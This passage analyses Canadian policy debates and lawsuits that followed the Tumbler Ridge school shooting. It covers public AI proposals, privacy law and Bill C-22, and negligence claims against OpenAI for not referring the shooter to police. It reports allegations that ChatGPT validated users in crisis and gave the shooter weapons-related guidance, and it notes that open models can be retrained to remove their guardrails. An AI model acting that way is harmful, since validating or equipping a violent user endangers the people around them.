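The essay also discussed federal spending on AI. The government had a $2 billion, five-year plan to expand Canadian computing power, and OpenAI was lobbying for a share. Sanders and Schneier argued that an American company with data centres in Canada would still answer to American law and its shareholders. They didn't consider Canadian AI companies a solution either, because those also exist to make a profit. Their plan goes further than the "sovereign AI" Eby promoted in May, which relied on private companies such as Telus.

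Their example was Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025 with federal funding. It has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Sanders and Schneier say it is perhaps a hundredth the size of the largest commercial models, which helps explain why it cost so much less. Anyone can use Apertus or build on it for free, and public computing centres in several countries run it.

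They judged Apertus to be a year or two behind the leading commercial models but good enough for most purposes. It may be good enough for summarising a doctor's notes, but few people would give up ChatGPT for a noticeably weaker chatbot. A public model could have affected Van Rootselaar only if she had used it.

In their essay, Sanders and Schneier wrote little about how public AI would have handled the shooter. They listed her case, along with copyright and bias, among the hard questions that companies settle in secret and public bodies could settle openly. They did not propose a reporting rule. A Canadian agency could have adopted the same "imminent and credible risk" test as OpenAI, even after a long public debate.

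Openness would still have some value, but OpenAI's test was already public in 2025, and the secrecy was mostly about how its leaders applied it. A public operator would also have to keep individual chats confidential, and it would have its own reputation to protect. The RCMP, which is a public body, has still not said whether Van Rootselaar brought to the school a gun that officers had once seized and returned.

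### Who could read the chats?

A public model's effect on privacy and safety would depend more on whose computers ran it than on who built it. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who could read the chats | Who would decide on a referral |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in June 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT under Eby's proposal | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to a legal minimum |
| A chatbot run by a public body | The public body | Its staff, under whatever rule it had |
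| A public model on the user's own computer | The user | Nobody |

A user who downloads an open model can discuss a massacre with it for months, and no company or agency will flag the conversation. People with some skill can also retrain the model to remove its guardrails. The openness that Sanders and Schneier admire in Apertus would therefore make a user like Van Rootselaar harder to notice than she was on ChatGPT.

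It is also their best reply to anyone who fears that public AI means state surveillance, because the government can't read chats that never leave a person's laptop. But they can't fully claim both this privacy and democratic oversight, because overseeing a dangerous conversation requires somebody to be able to see it.

### Is a public option a takeover?

*The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* by Nigel Hannaford (2026) was the main criticism of the proposal. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Calgary organisation that funds lawyers in cases about the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, published the report on 5 May. That was a week before Eby's Web Summit speech, so the report was not a response to the claim that the shooter had used ChatGPT to plan the attack.

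Nationalizing an industry usually means the state takes over existing companies. Sanders and Schneier wanted Canada to build something new and leave ChatGPT alone. Hannaford describes this correctly at one point, saying that public AI would be to information technology what the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, is to broadcasting. Elsewhere he warns of government control of private AI companies, including nationalization. His comparison with the CBC weakens that warning, because private broadcasters compete with the CBC and nobody has to watch it.

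Schneier posted the essay on his blog as *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), a title that invited the confusion. One of the first readers to comment took "nationalized" to mean run by the government, and therefore expensive and inefficient. That is a reasonable worry about the quality of a public model, but it isn't a reason to think private models would disappear.

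Later, in August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) did propose a takeover, but for the United States. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* suggested turning both companies into public agencies if investors lost faith in them. National laboratories would develop the models, and something like a public utility would run the data centres. Canada could ban or regulate ChatGPT, but it has no realistic way to take over OpenAI, because OpenAI is an American company.

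Hannaford also thinks Ottawa is already doing what Sanders and Schneier want, because it is paying for a Canadian-owned supercomputer. He takes "Canadian-owned" to mean government-owned, although Telus is Canadian-owned and private. A supercomputer is also not an AI model, and private companies can rent time on it. Sanders and Schneier had complained that the government saw its computing plan as a way to attract private capital.

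He departs furthest from the essay when he says it calls for a state-controlled system that cannot "fall asleep at its post" and miss alarming chats. The essay doesn't contain that phrase, which he puts in quotation marks, or the idea that public AI should report its users.

### Would the state read your thoughts?

Hannaford argues that users of state-run AI would have privacy only as long as the government chose not to look. He compares it to a work laptop, which feels private although the employer can monitor it. He also fears political bias, and points to federal rules on Canadian content in streaming and to the freezing of protesters' bank accounts in 2022. The freezing of accounts is his best example, because courts have since ruled against the government's use of emergency powers in that case.

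But section 8 of the Charter restrains the state and generally doesn't apply to private companies, so OpenAI can scan its users' chats without breaching it. A federal department that scanned chats with its own chatbot would have to justify the scanning in court if a user challenged it. Universities are a less certain case, since the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1990 that the Charter did not generally apply to them. Parliament could remove the doubt by writing privacy rules into the law that created the public model. Canada's public hospitals hold records at least as sensitive as most chats, and police can't simply browse them.

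Canadians don't seem to share Hannaford's view that the state is the greater danger. Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, cites a survey for the federal privacy commissioner in which 62 per cent of respondents trusted the government to respect their privacy and 40 per cent trusted businesses. Their trust may be misplaced, and the survey did not ask about a government chatbot, but the results suggest that many would not see a move from OpenAI to a public body as a loss of privacy.

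His objection is stronger where people would have no choice. An adult who distrusts a public chatbot can use another, but a pupil whose school assigns an AI tutor may not be able to, and neither may someone who has to use an AI system to find a government job programme. Sanders and Schneier want public AI in both settings. These systems could collect what children find difficult or what unemployed people fear, and they would belong to the same government that makes decisions about them.

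Hannaford's argument about regulated private companies is better still. He expects them to be overcautious and report anyone who looks remotely suspicious, most of whom would be innocent. He says the companies would in effect become deputies in a state surveillance programme.

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman in March that once governments can demand personal information, they always find a reason why the public good requires it. Taylor Owen replied in the same article that companies were already monitoring conversations without regulation: "We just don't know how and by whom." Both are right, and Owen's point makes it harder to defend doing nothing. Companies also have a reason to over-report under the present system, since victims' families may sue them for staying silent. A law could reduce that pressure by forbidding reports below a set level of danger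 and requiring them above it.

### Is Eby's threshold the same kind of thing?

Hannaford quotes Eby as saying that a minimum reporting threshold would put the protection of children ahead of "the interests of shareholders", and says this argument is similar to Sanders and Schneier's. Eby shares their distrust of a company that weighs public safety against its profits, but his remedy was a rule for private companies, which he wanted to attract to the province. A country could adopt his threshold or build a public model without doing the other.

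Treating the two as one policy lets Hannaford argue against the broadest version of each. He does not discuss a duty limited to grave threats, although his own recommendations leave room for one. He asks Parliament to do three things:

- resist calls to nationalize AI or control it centrally
- reject Bill C-22, the federal lawful access bill
- keep strong warrant requirements, and limit state access to "serious, imminent, and credible threats"

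In the last recommendation, Hannaford accepts that the state should sometimes see what a person told a chatbot. The recommendation's wording is very close to the test OpenAI used in June 2025. So he and OpenAI roughly agreed about how much danger justifies telling the police, and his disagreement with Eby is largely about how the police should find out.

A warrant doesn't solve that problem by itself, because an officer needs grounds to ask a judge for someone's messages and can't base those grounds on messages that only the company has seen. Hannaford objects to companies volunteering "concerning" material outside the warrant process, but he doesn't say what OpenAI should have done if its reviewers had found a threat that met his standard.

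The law could require a company to send police a name and a short explanation when its reviewers believe that a user might kill someone. Police would then need a judge's order to see the conversations, except in an emergency. Police sought the shooter's records in roughly this way after the attack.

The Conservatives, who worry about privacy, already support part of this idea. Osman reported that Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner tabled an online harms bill in 2025 that would cover AI platforms and have a judge decide on access to personal information. Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible for online safety, said in February that he was interested in discussing it with her.

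A two-step rule would still have failed in this case if it had kept Hannaford's word "imminent" and reviewers had read that word as OpenAI did. They would have had to read it more broadly, as the Supreme Court did in *Smith v. Jones*, where a danger could be urgent without a set date. Hannaford may think that protecting privacy justifies missing the occasional case, but his report would be stronger if he had said so.

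### The report's mistakes

The report's most serious factual mistake is Hannaford's claim that "a full eight months" separated the attack from the shooter's use of ChatGPT, which Hannaford gives as one reason to doubt that regulation would have helped. More than two months before the report, OpenAI had disclosed that the shooter held a second account after the June ban. Mark Follman later reported that she used that account on the day of the attack, which nobody outside the company and the police could have known in May. But Hannaford had no basis for saying that she had stopped in June, and the error leaves out the period when a rule on returning users might have helped most.

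Hannaford also writes in his summary that the chats did not amount to an "imminent danger" *or* a "credible risk". OpenAI's test required both, so his wording wrongly implies that the company had ruled out any credible risk. He gives the test correctly later in the report.

Other errors matter less because they don't affect the constitutional argument, which depends on the court decisions the report cites. The summary calls Tumbler Ridge Canada's deadliest mass shooting since 1989, but the 2020 attack in Nova Scotia was deadlier. The claim is true only of school shootings, as the body of the report correctly states. A footnote also attributes the civil claim by the family of Maya Gebala, the wounded 12-year-old, to the shooter's family.

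### What the Charter cases protect

Hannaford relies on four decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. In each, police had obtained private information without a warrant that covered it:

- In *R. v. Duarte* (1990), police secretly recorded a suspect's conversation with an informer and an undercover officer, who had both agreed to the recording. The court held that their agreement did not replace a warrant.
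- In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), police asked an internet provider for the name behind an address that someone had used to share child sexual abuse material. The court held that the request was a search, and that anonymity online is part of privacy.
- In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), police found a man's text messages on his accomplice's phone. The court held that the sender could still expect privacy in them.
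- In *R. v. Reeves* (2018), a woman let police take a computer that she shared with her partner. The court held that she could not give up his rights for him.

Together, they give Hannaford a good answer to the claim that people lose their privacy by typing into a company's computer. Chats with a machine may deserve more protection than text messages, since people use them to try out thoughts they have not shared with anyone.

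But none of these cases prevents a person from giving the police a tip. In *Reeves*, the woman had first reported seeing what she believed was child sexual abuse material on the computer. The court objected to officers taking the computer on her consent alone. In *Duarte*, the judges accepted that anyone who confides in another person risks that person going to the police, and distinguished this from the state secretly making a recording. These distinctions fit a rule that a company may warn the police but needs a judge's order before handing over the conversations.

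*(Un)forced Errors* (Khoo, Israel and Robertson, 2026), by researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, makes a stronger privacy case than Hannaford does. It discusses a clause in Bill C-22 that Hannaford doesn't mention. As introduced, the clause says that police may receive "any information" that a person or telecommunications provider gives them voluntarily and without being asked. OpenAI refers cases to Canadian police voluntarily, so if a court treated OpenAI as a "person" under the clause, the clause would be more directly relevant to Tumbler Ridge than anything else in the bill.

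Khoo and colleagues argue that voluntary disclosure isn't enough. If police rely on consent to search private information, the search is lawful only if the person whose privacy is at stake consents and understands what they are agreeing to. They cite *R. v. Cole* (2012), in which a school board found material on a teacher's work laptop and gave the laptop to police. The Supreme Court held that the board could not consent to a police search on the teacher's behalf, even though it owned the laptop. The ruling also weakens Hannaford's comparison with work laptops, because an employer's power to monitor a computer does not give police the right to search it.

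On this view, OpenAI cannot waive its users' rights, just as the school board could not waive the teacher's. A reporting law would make the problem worse, because the company would be acting on the state's orders and no judge would review the case first.

This is a strong objection to routinely sending police full transcripts, but a weaker one to sending a short warning about a threat to life. Khoo and colleagues accept that police may listen to witnesses, use what they learn to seek a warrant, and act without one in urgent circumstances. It is harder to say whether a company that scans millions of conversations counts as a witness, and the decisions they cite do not settle that question.

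### Would people stop asking?

Hannaford also argues that people who expect surveillance will censor themselves. He cites a 2013 survey of American writers by the research firm FDR Group and PEN America, a writers' organisation. The survey followed the revelation that the US National Security Agency was collecting communications data on a huge scale. By his account, 85 per cent of the writers were worried about government surveillance and 16 per cent had avoided writing or speaking about certain topics.

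The 16 per cent figure matters because it counts writers who had changed their behaviour, although it is self-reported. If a similar share of ChatGPT's users stopped asking about violence, some novelists and researchers would lose a useful tool, and some frightened people would not ask for help. But the writers were reacting to secret surveillance of almost everyone, and many of them write about politics for a living. A published rule that covered only threats to life might have a much smaller effect. It might also have a larger effect on people with violent thoughts they would never act on, because they are the most likely to fear a police visit.

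### Where Bill C-22 stands

Hannaford presents Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, as part of the same drift towards state control of AI. He concedes that the government has not offered it as a way to prevent mass shootings. The bill grew out of a 2025 bill that predated the attack. When ministers introduced it on 12 March 2026, Gary Anandasangaree, the public safety minister, said that lawful access was a separate issue from OpenAI's knowledge of the shooter, according to Global News' *Police will get new powers for online data in tweaked ‘lawful access’* (2026). The bill did not include the reporting duty Eby had requested.

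The government argues that police investigations have fallen behind technology. Ottawa's police chief told Global News that officers investigating a case of sexualised deepfake images waited between 12 days and 11 weeks for data from six social media accounts. The bill would let a judge order a company to identify a customer when police have reasonable grounds to *suspect* an offence. Police now generally need reasonable grounds to *believe* that an offence has occurred, which means it must be probable, not just possible.

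Hannaford is right that this lowers the standard, but he overstates what police would get. The new order covers subscriber information such as names, addresses and phone numbers. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal government pitches new bill increasing law enforcement’s access to information*, police could not use it to obtain communication logs, let alone the text of a chat. Judges could already order companies to produce some metadata (records of when, where and with whom someone communicated) on reasonable suspicion, although Hannaford says the lower standard is new for metadata too. Federal officials said the bill could not force foreign companies such as OpenAI to answer a Canadian request for data.

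Even the narrower order has serious critics. In testimony to the House of Commons committee that studied the bill, published in *Privacy, Online Harms and Lawful Access* (2026), Halifax privacy lawyer David Fraser warned that police could demand the identifiers of every device a customer owned. He also warned that courts would find the order unconstitutional unless Parliament narrowed it or raised the standard.

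 His objection was to police powers in general, and he was not making a point about chatbots.

The second half of the bill worries privacy lawyers more. It would let the government require companies to build the technical means for lawful access and to keep metadata about all their users, including people who aren't suspected of anything. The bill's definition of an "electronic service provider" is broad enough to cover ChatGPT. Whether OpenAI would have to keep any metadata depends on regulations and orders that the government has not yet made.

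Hannaford's figure of up to a year for metadata retention was correct when he wrote, but in June, amendments in the House of Commons SECU Committee's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026) cut the maximum to six months. The House passed the bill that month after the government shut down debate, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* (2026).

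The Senate's national security committee made 11 more changes in November but kept mandatory data retention. According to *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026), the committee rejected a proposal to limit retention to data that companies already collect, and a motion to reopen the question failed on a 6–6 tie. An AI company might therefore have to record data about its users that it would not otherwise collect.

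None of this would have exposed the danger in June 2025. Metadata could have shown that Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT and when, but not that she was describing gun violence. Police would also have needed a reason to look, because the bill's powers help officers who already have a suspect. Eby's complaint, however, was that a company told nobody about a worrying user.

Geist (2026) reported in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the Senate passed the bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, after defeating an amendment to protect encryption. The bill now goes back to the House, which must decide whether to accept the Senate's changes. The most important change would require the government to be satisfied that each obligation it imposes on a company is necessary and proportionate. The government opposed that change in the Senate and has a large enough majority in the House to remove it.

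## What must the lawsuits against OpenAI prove?

Most of the people suing OpenAI could win without proving Eby's claim that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Their main accusation is that the company should have called the police in June 2025, which doesn't depend on what she later did with the chatbot. The planning claim matters a great deal to their other accusation, that ChatGPT itself helped her. As of 5 December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on whether either accusation could go to trial.

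### Who is suing?

| Filed in 2026 | Court | Plaintiffs | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Supreme Court of British Columbia | Cia Edmonds and her daughters, Maya and Dahlia Gebala | Damages |
| 29 April | US federal court, Northern California | The families of Maya Gebala and of the six people killed at the school, in seven suits | Damages |
| 2 September | Same | Thirty people who were at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal | Damages |
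| 21 September | Same | The government of British Columbia | Its costs, and an order on how OpenAI handles violent chats |

Edmonds' claim names five OpenAI companies as defendants, according to the Western Standard. The American suits also name Sam Altman. *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that Edmonds alleged in her March filing that ChatGPT had equipped the shooter. The accusation against the chatbot itself therefore predates Eby's speech.

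*Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI* (Sagan, 2026) reports that the Gebala family sued again in California seven weeks later, alongside relatives of five dead children and an educational assistant. Edelson PC, which filed the April complaints, says they allege negligence, wrongful death, product liability, and aiding and abetting.

By mid-November OpenAI faced 41 suits in California. The families and survivors had brought 37 of them, the province and the local school district had brought one each, and other plaintiffs had brought the remaining two.

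### How the province came to sue

Niki Sharma, then the attorney general, announced on 7 July that British Columbia had hired lawyers in the province and in California. Kyla Lee, a Vancouver lawyer, writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that Sharma wanted to pursue OpenAI's "decision-makers" as well as the company. Lee says the legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

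An attempt at mediation had failed by 3 September, when Eby said that OpenAI had walked away. He called this inexcusable and disgraceful, and blamed it for the thirty new suits, The Canadian Press reported. He also said the failure showed that AI companies "can't be trusted to regulate themselves".

OpenAI has not publicly explained why the talks ended. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that week that the company would "continue to engage in good faith", which neither confirms nor denies that it had left. Mediation is normally confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI refused to negotiate or only refused to pay what the victims wanted.

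Eby is probably right that the breakdown prompted the thirty suits. California and British Columbia both generally allow two years to sue over an injury, so the survivors didn't have to file in September to meet a deadline. But the breakdown can't be the main reason for the province's suit, because the province hired its lawyers two months before Eby spoke.

In the same remarks, Eby spoke of horrors "that OpenAI was involved in and materially contributed to". This is a stronger causal claim than any published quotation from his Web Summit speech, but it isn't clear what contribution he meant. He may have meant only the company's failure to report the shooter to the police, which he had just described as "negligence".

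### Did OpenAI owe the victims anything?

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, that this caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law will compensate. OpenAI's lawyers have concentrated on the duty, because the claim fails without one.

The victims were strangers to OpenAI, even if some of them used ChatGPT, because the case doesn't depend on their use of it. In California and Canada, people generally don't legally have to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. Someone who overhears a threat on a bus and says nothing may have behaved badly, but the victim usually can't sue him.

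There are exceptions for special relationships. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A court first decides whether a relationship or some other circumstance creates a duty to protect. If so, it considers whether policy reasons, such as the burden on defendants, should limit or remove that duty.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in an October filing that OpenAI's position was like that of the psychologist in *Tarasoff*, who knew his patient was dangerous. He argued that ChatGPT acts as a kind of therapist for some users and did so for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers replied on 18 November that neither the company nor its chatbot is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

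That reply is correct but not decisive. California's statute mostly protects therapists, by limiting their liability to cases in which a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If OpenAI isn't a therapist, it doesn't get that protection. Because judges created the *Tarasoff* duty, they could also recognise a new relationship between a company and a user whose violent messages its staff have read.

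The plaintiffs would have to extend the *Tarasoff* rule a long way, though. A therapist meets the patient, has professional training and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers had several days of text. *Tarasoff* also involved one intended victim, and nobody has shown that Van Rootselaar had named any by June 2025. A judge would also worry that a duty covering one alarming user might cover hundreds of thousands.

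The province seems to be making a different argument. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "stayed silent and assumed the risk of anything that transpired", according to Weichel, and that the company had told the public it protected them from ChatGPT's known dangers. American courts sometimes hold that someone who takes on a protective job must do it carefully, even if they had no duty to take it on. OpenAI did take on the job of reviewing violent accounts. But this rule usually requires that the careless work made the danger worse or that somebody relied on it. It is hard to see who in Tumbler Ridge relied on OpenAI's reviewers, since almost nobody knew they existed.

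### What would count as carelessness?

If OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs must show that a reasonable company would have called the police. Their case looks fairly strong on this point. McIntyre reported that they allege two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If the company's records confirm this, OpenAI will have to explain to a jury why its leaders didn't follow the recommendation.

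OpenAI has said it would now refer the same account, but the plaintiffs may not be able to use that statement to prove negligence. American federal courts generally don't allow safety improvements made after an injury to be used as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The rule doesn't cover improvements made before the injury. O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had brought in experts on its criteria several months earlier, so the date of the change could decide whether the jury hears about it.

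British Columbia's Apology Act bars the province's courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. U.S. federal courts have no equivalent general rule, so Altman's letter of apology may be more useful to the plaintiffs in San Francisco than it would be in Vancouver.

### Would a warning probably have worked?

To win damages for OpenAI's failure to call the police, the plaintiffs will have to show that a call had a better than even chance of preventing the attack. On the public evidence, it probably didn't, because police would have had to keep guns out of the house for eight months.

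California courts have been strict about this in medical cases. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), the state's Court of Appeal ruled that a man could not recover damages for his wife's death from cancer based on poor treatment after the point when she would probably have died even with proper care. By the same reasoning, if police would have had a 40 per cent chance of stopping Van Rootselaar, the families would recover nothing, rather than 40 per cent of their losses.

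The families could still succeed. They will be able to question police officers and doctors under oath, if the court can compel them to testify, and may learn that an officer would have taken the chats straight to a judge. They can also argue that OpenAI had another chance with the second account, when there was less time for a seizure to be reversed before the attack. To make that argument, they would need to show that the company knew about the account or should have known.

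OpenAI can also blame other people. For harms such as the loss of a child's companionship, California law makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, and jurors can assign shares to people who aren't in the lawsuit. A jury that found OpenAI negligent could still put most of the blame on the shooter, and some on James Cody Bryant or on whoever returned the guns.

### When does the planning claim matter?

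The September plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew from Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT that she was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). They don't need to prove this much, because a company can be careless about a dangerous user who has no plan yet. If they can't prove that OpenAI knew of a plan, they can still argue that it should have seen the danger.

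The claims about ChatGPT's design and answers accuse OpenAI of creating or increasing a danger, not just of ignoring one.

| Legal claim | Does Eby's planning claim have to be true? | The plaintiffs' main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI negligently failed to warn police | No, though proof of planning before the ban would help | Showing a duty to strangers, and that a call would probably have worked |
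| ChatGPT was a defective product | Usually, unless the jury accepts that it encouraged her without helping her plan | Showing that its answers made a difference to the attack |
| OpenAI aided and abetted the killings | Very nearly | Showing that OpenAI knew what she intended and gave substantial help |

Accusing OpenAI of creating a danger avoids much of the argument about duty, because everyone must take ordinary care not to cause harm, even without a special relationship. California's Supreme Court also decided in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) that bystanders hurt by a defective product can sue its manufacturer even though they didn't buy it. So if a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, the families won't lose merely because they weren't OpenAI's customers.

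The province also alleges that ChatGPT had a record of "continuing to mirror and validate users in crisis" and of producing content that OpenAI's own rules prohibited. It calls the company's protections "inadequate and unenforced". A jury could accept all of that without finding that the shooter planned the attack with ChatGPT. It would still have to find that validation from a chatbot made her more likely to kill, which is harder to prove than help with a piece of equipment. The printed ammunition magazine is the best evidence of that kind of help, but the plaintiffs would have to connect it to a death.

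Aiding and abetting is the hardest claim to prove. It normally requires actual knowledge of the wrong the other person intends, and OpenAI says it saw no credible or imminent planning in the shooter's banned account. The plaintiffs will probably need to show what human employees read. They might argue instead that ChatGPT "knew" what the shooter told it, but no established rule treats a chatbot's processing of a message as its maker's knowledge.

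### Is a chatbot's answer free speech?

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protects conversations with its chatbot as it does books and video games. American courts usually protect the makers of violent entertainment. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a California appeal court rejected a negligence claim by a girl whose attackers had allegedly copied a scene from a television film, because the network had not incited the attack.

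Courts can treat instructions differently from other speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeal court in Virginia allowed victims' families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, but the case shows that being a book doesn't automatically protect a work from a lawsuit. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as protected speech.

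The free-speech defence suits the design claims far better than the failure-to-warn claim. The families' main complaint is that OpenAI's leaders didn't alert the police, which has little to do with whether ChatGPT's output is protected speech. OpenAI could object that a duty to warn forces it to speak, but American law already requires companies to report other things, including child sexual abuse material.

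### What does the province say it lost?

British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for losses that include the costs of mental-health care and of replacing Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. Demolition of the old building began in the summer. Officials have said any money the province wins will go towards supporting the town, including the new school.

These claims are riskier than the families', because American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services. A California appeal court did so in 1986, when San Luis Obispo County sued anti-nuclear protesters for the cost of policing their demonstrations. Counselling for a traumatised town looks much like a public service. The claim for the school is closer to a claim for damaged property, which governments can usually make, but OpenAI can argue that the shooter left the building standing and officials chose to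 demolish it. School boards own most public schools in British Columbia, so the province and the school district may also be claiming for the same loss.

The province could have tried to change the law first. It has passed statutes that let it sue tobacco and opioid companies for public health costs, and in 2024 it introduced a broader bill covering other harmful products. Eby's government put that bill on hold after social media companies agreed to talks.

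The order on violent chats would give the province some of what Eby had failed to get from Ottawa. A judge could require OpenAI to follow particular rules, with penalties for disobedience, but the order would not bind other AI companies. OpenAI can also reply that it has changed its criteria since the shooting. The province would then need to show that the new criteria still miss users like Van Rootselaar, which requires referral data that OpenAI has not published.

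### San Francisco or British Columbia?

OpenAI first argued that the lawsuits belonged in Canada because the victims, police officers, mental-health staff and much of the evidence on causation were in British Columbia, beyond a California court's power to summon them, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). By 18 September, it had filed dozens of motions to dismiss. In one, it called the province's courts and jurors "best suited" to questions about policing, mental-health treatment, firearms and schools, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

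The individual plaintiffs answered on 5 November that nearly everyone who had reviewed the shooter's account was in California. Sharma had given a similar reason for filing there, saying that the decision not to report was made in the United States.

Each side is right about half of the case. The evidence on whether OpenAI was careless is mostly in California, where a San Francisco court could more easily make OpenAI's reviewers testify. The evidence on whether calling the police would have prevented the attack is mostly in British Columbia, where a Vancouver court could more easily question the officers who dealt with the guns.

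The plaintiffs also argued that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with compensation for little more than funeral costs. The province mainly compensates relatives for financial losses, and courts recognize few such losses when a 12-year-old dies. Canada's Supreme Court also capped damages for pain and suffering at $100,000 in 1978. Adjusted for inflation, the cap is now well over $400,000, which is small for a child with a permanent brain injury.

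That argument is stronger morally than legally. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that less generous law abroad is not normally a good reason to keep a case in the United States, unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it amounts to none. The court also gave less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. The Gebalas' March claim doesn't help the plaintiffs either, because it suggests that at least one family thought a British Columbia court could hear the case.

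If Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley accepts OpenAI's argument about forum, the families can sue again in British Columbia, where OpenAI will still have to answer the accusation of negligence. The November motion goes further and asks her to dismiss all 41 suits on the grounds that OpenAI and Altman had no duty to warn and that the First Amendment protects the chats. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in a complaint are true, so a ruling for the plaintiffs would let their claims proceed without deciding whether the chats were as bad as they allege.

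### What the judge has decided so far

On 3 December Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, with narrow redactions. She found that the company had given no specific and compelling reason for secrecy, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the RCMP investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the RCMP had not asked for the logs to be sealed, and the province opposed sealing them.

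OpenAI also failed to persuade her that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. That could hurt the company later, because if the Act doesn't cover chatbots, OpenAI can't say the law discouraged it from calling the police in June 2025.

The plaintiffs wanted some redactions themselves. Corley agreed to withhold from the public chats involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons, and told the parties to meet within 14 days about submitting them under seal. Her description of the chats gives Follman's reports some support from outside the press. Her decision also means the public may not see the chats most relevant to Eby's planning claim, although the court will.

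She refused to redact possible sexual content, writing that ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" were a central issue in the cases. The claims about the chatbot's answers therefore matter in their own right, apart from the complaint about the missing phone call. They may also be harder for OpenAI to defend against if Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she was under 18, since the province alleges that the company promised to protect minors.

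OpenAI is fighting over documents in British Columbia too. The province's privacy commissioner asked the company for information about its policies and ChatGPT's exchanges with the shooter, opened an investigation in June after it did not comply, and ordered it in September to hand over the material. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner can't award the families damages, but the investigation covers whether ChatGPT's responses might influence behaviour, which the families will have to prove to hold OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT wrote.
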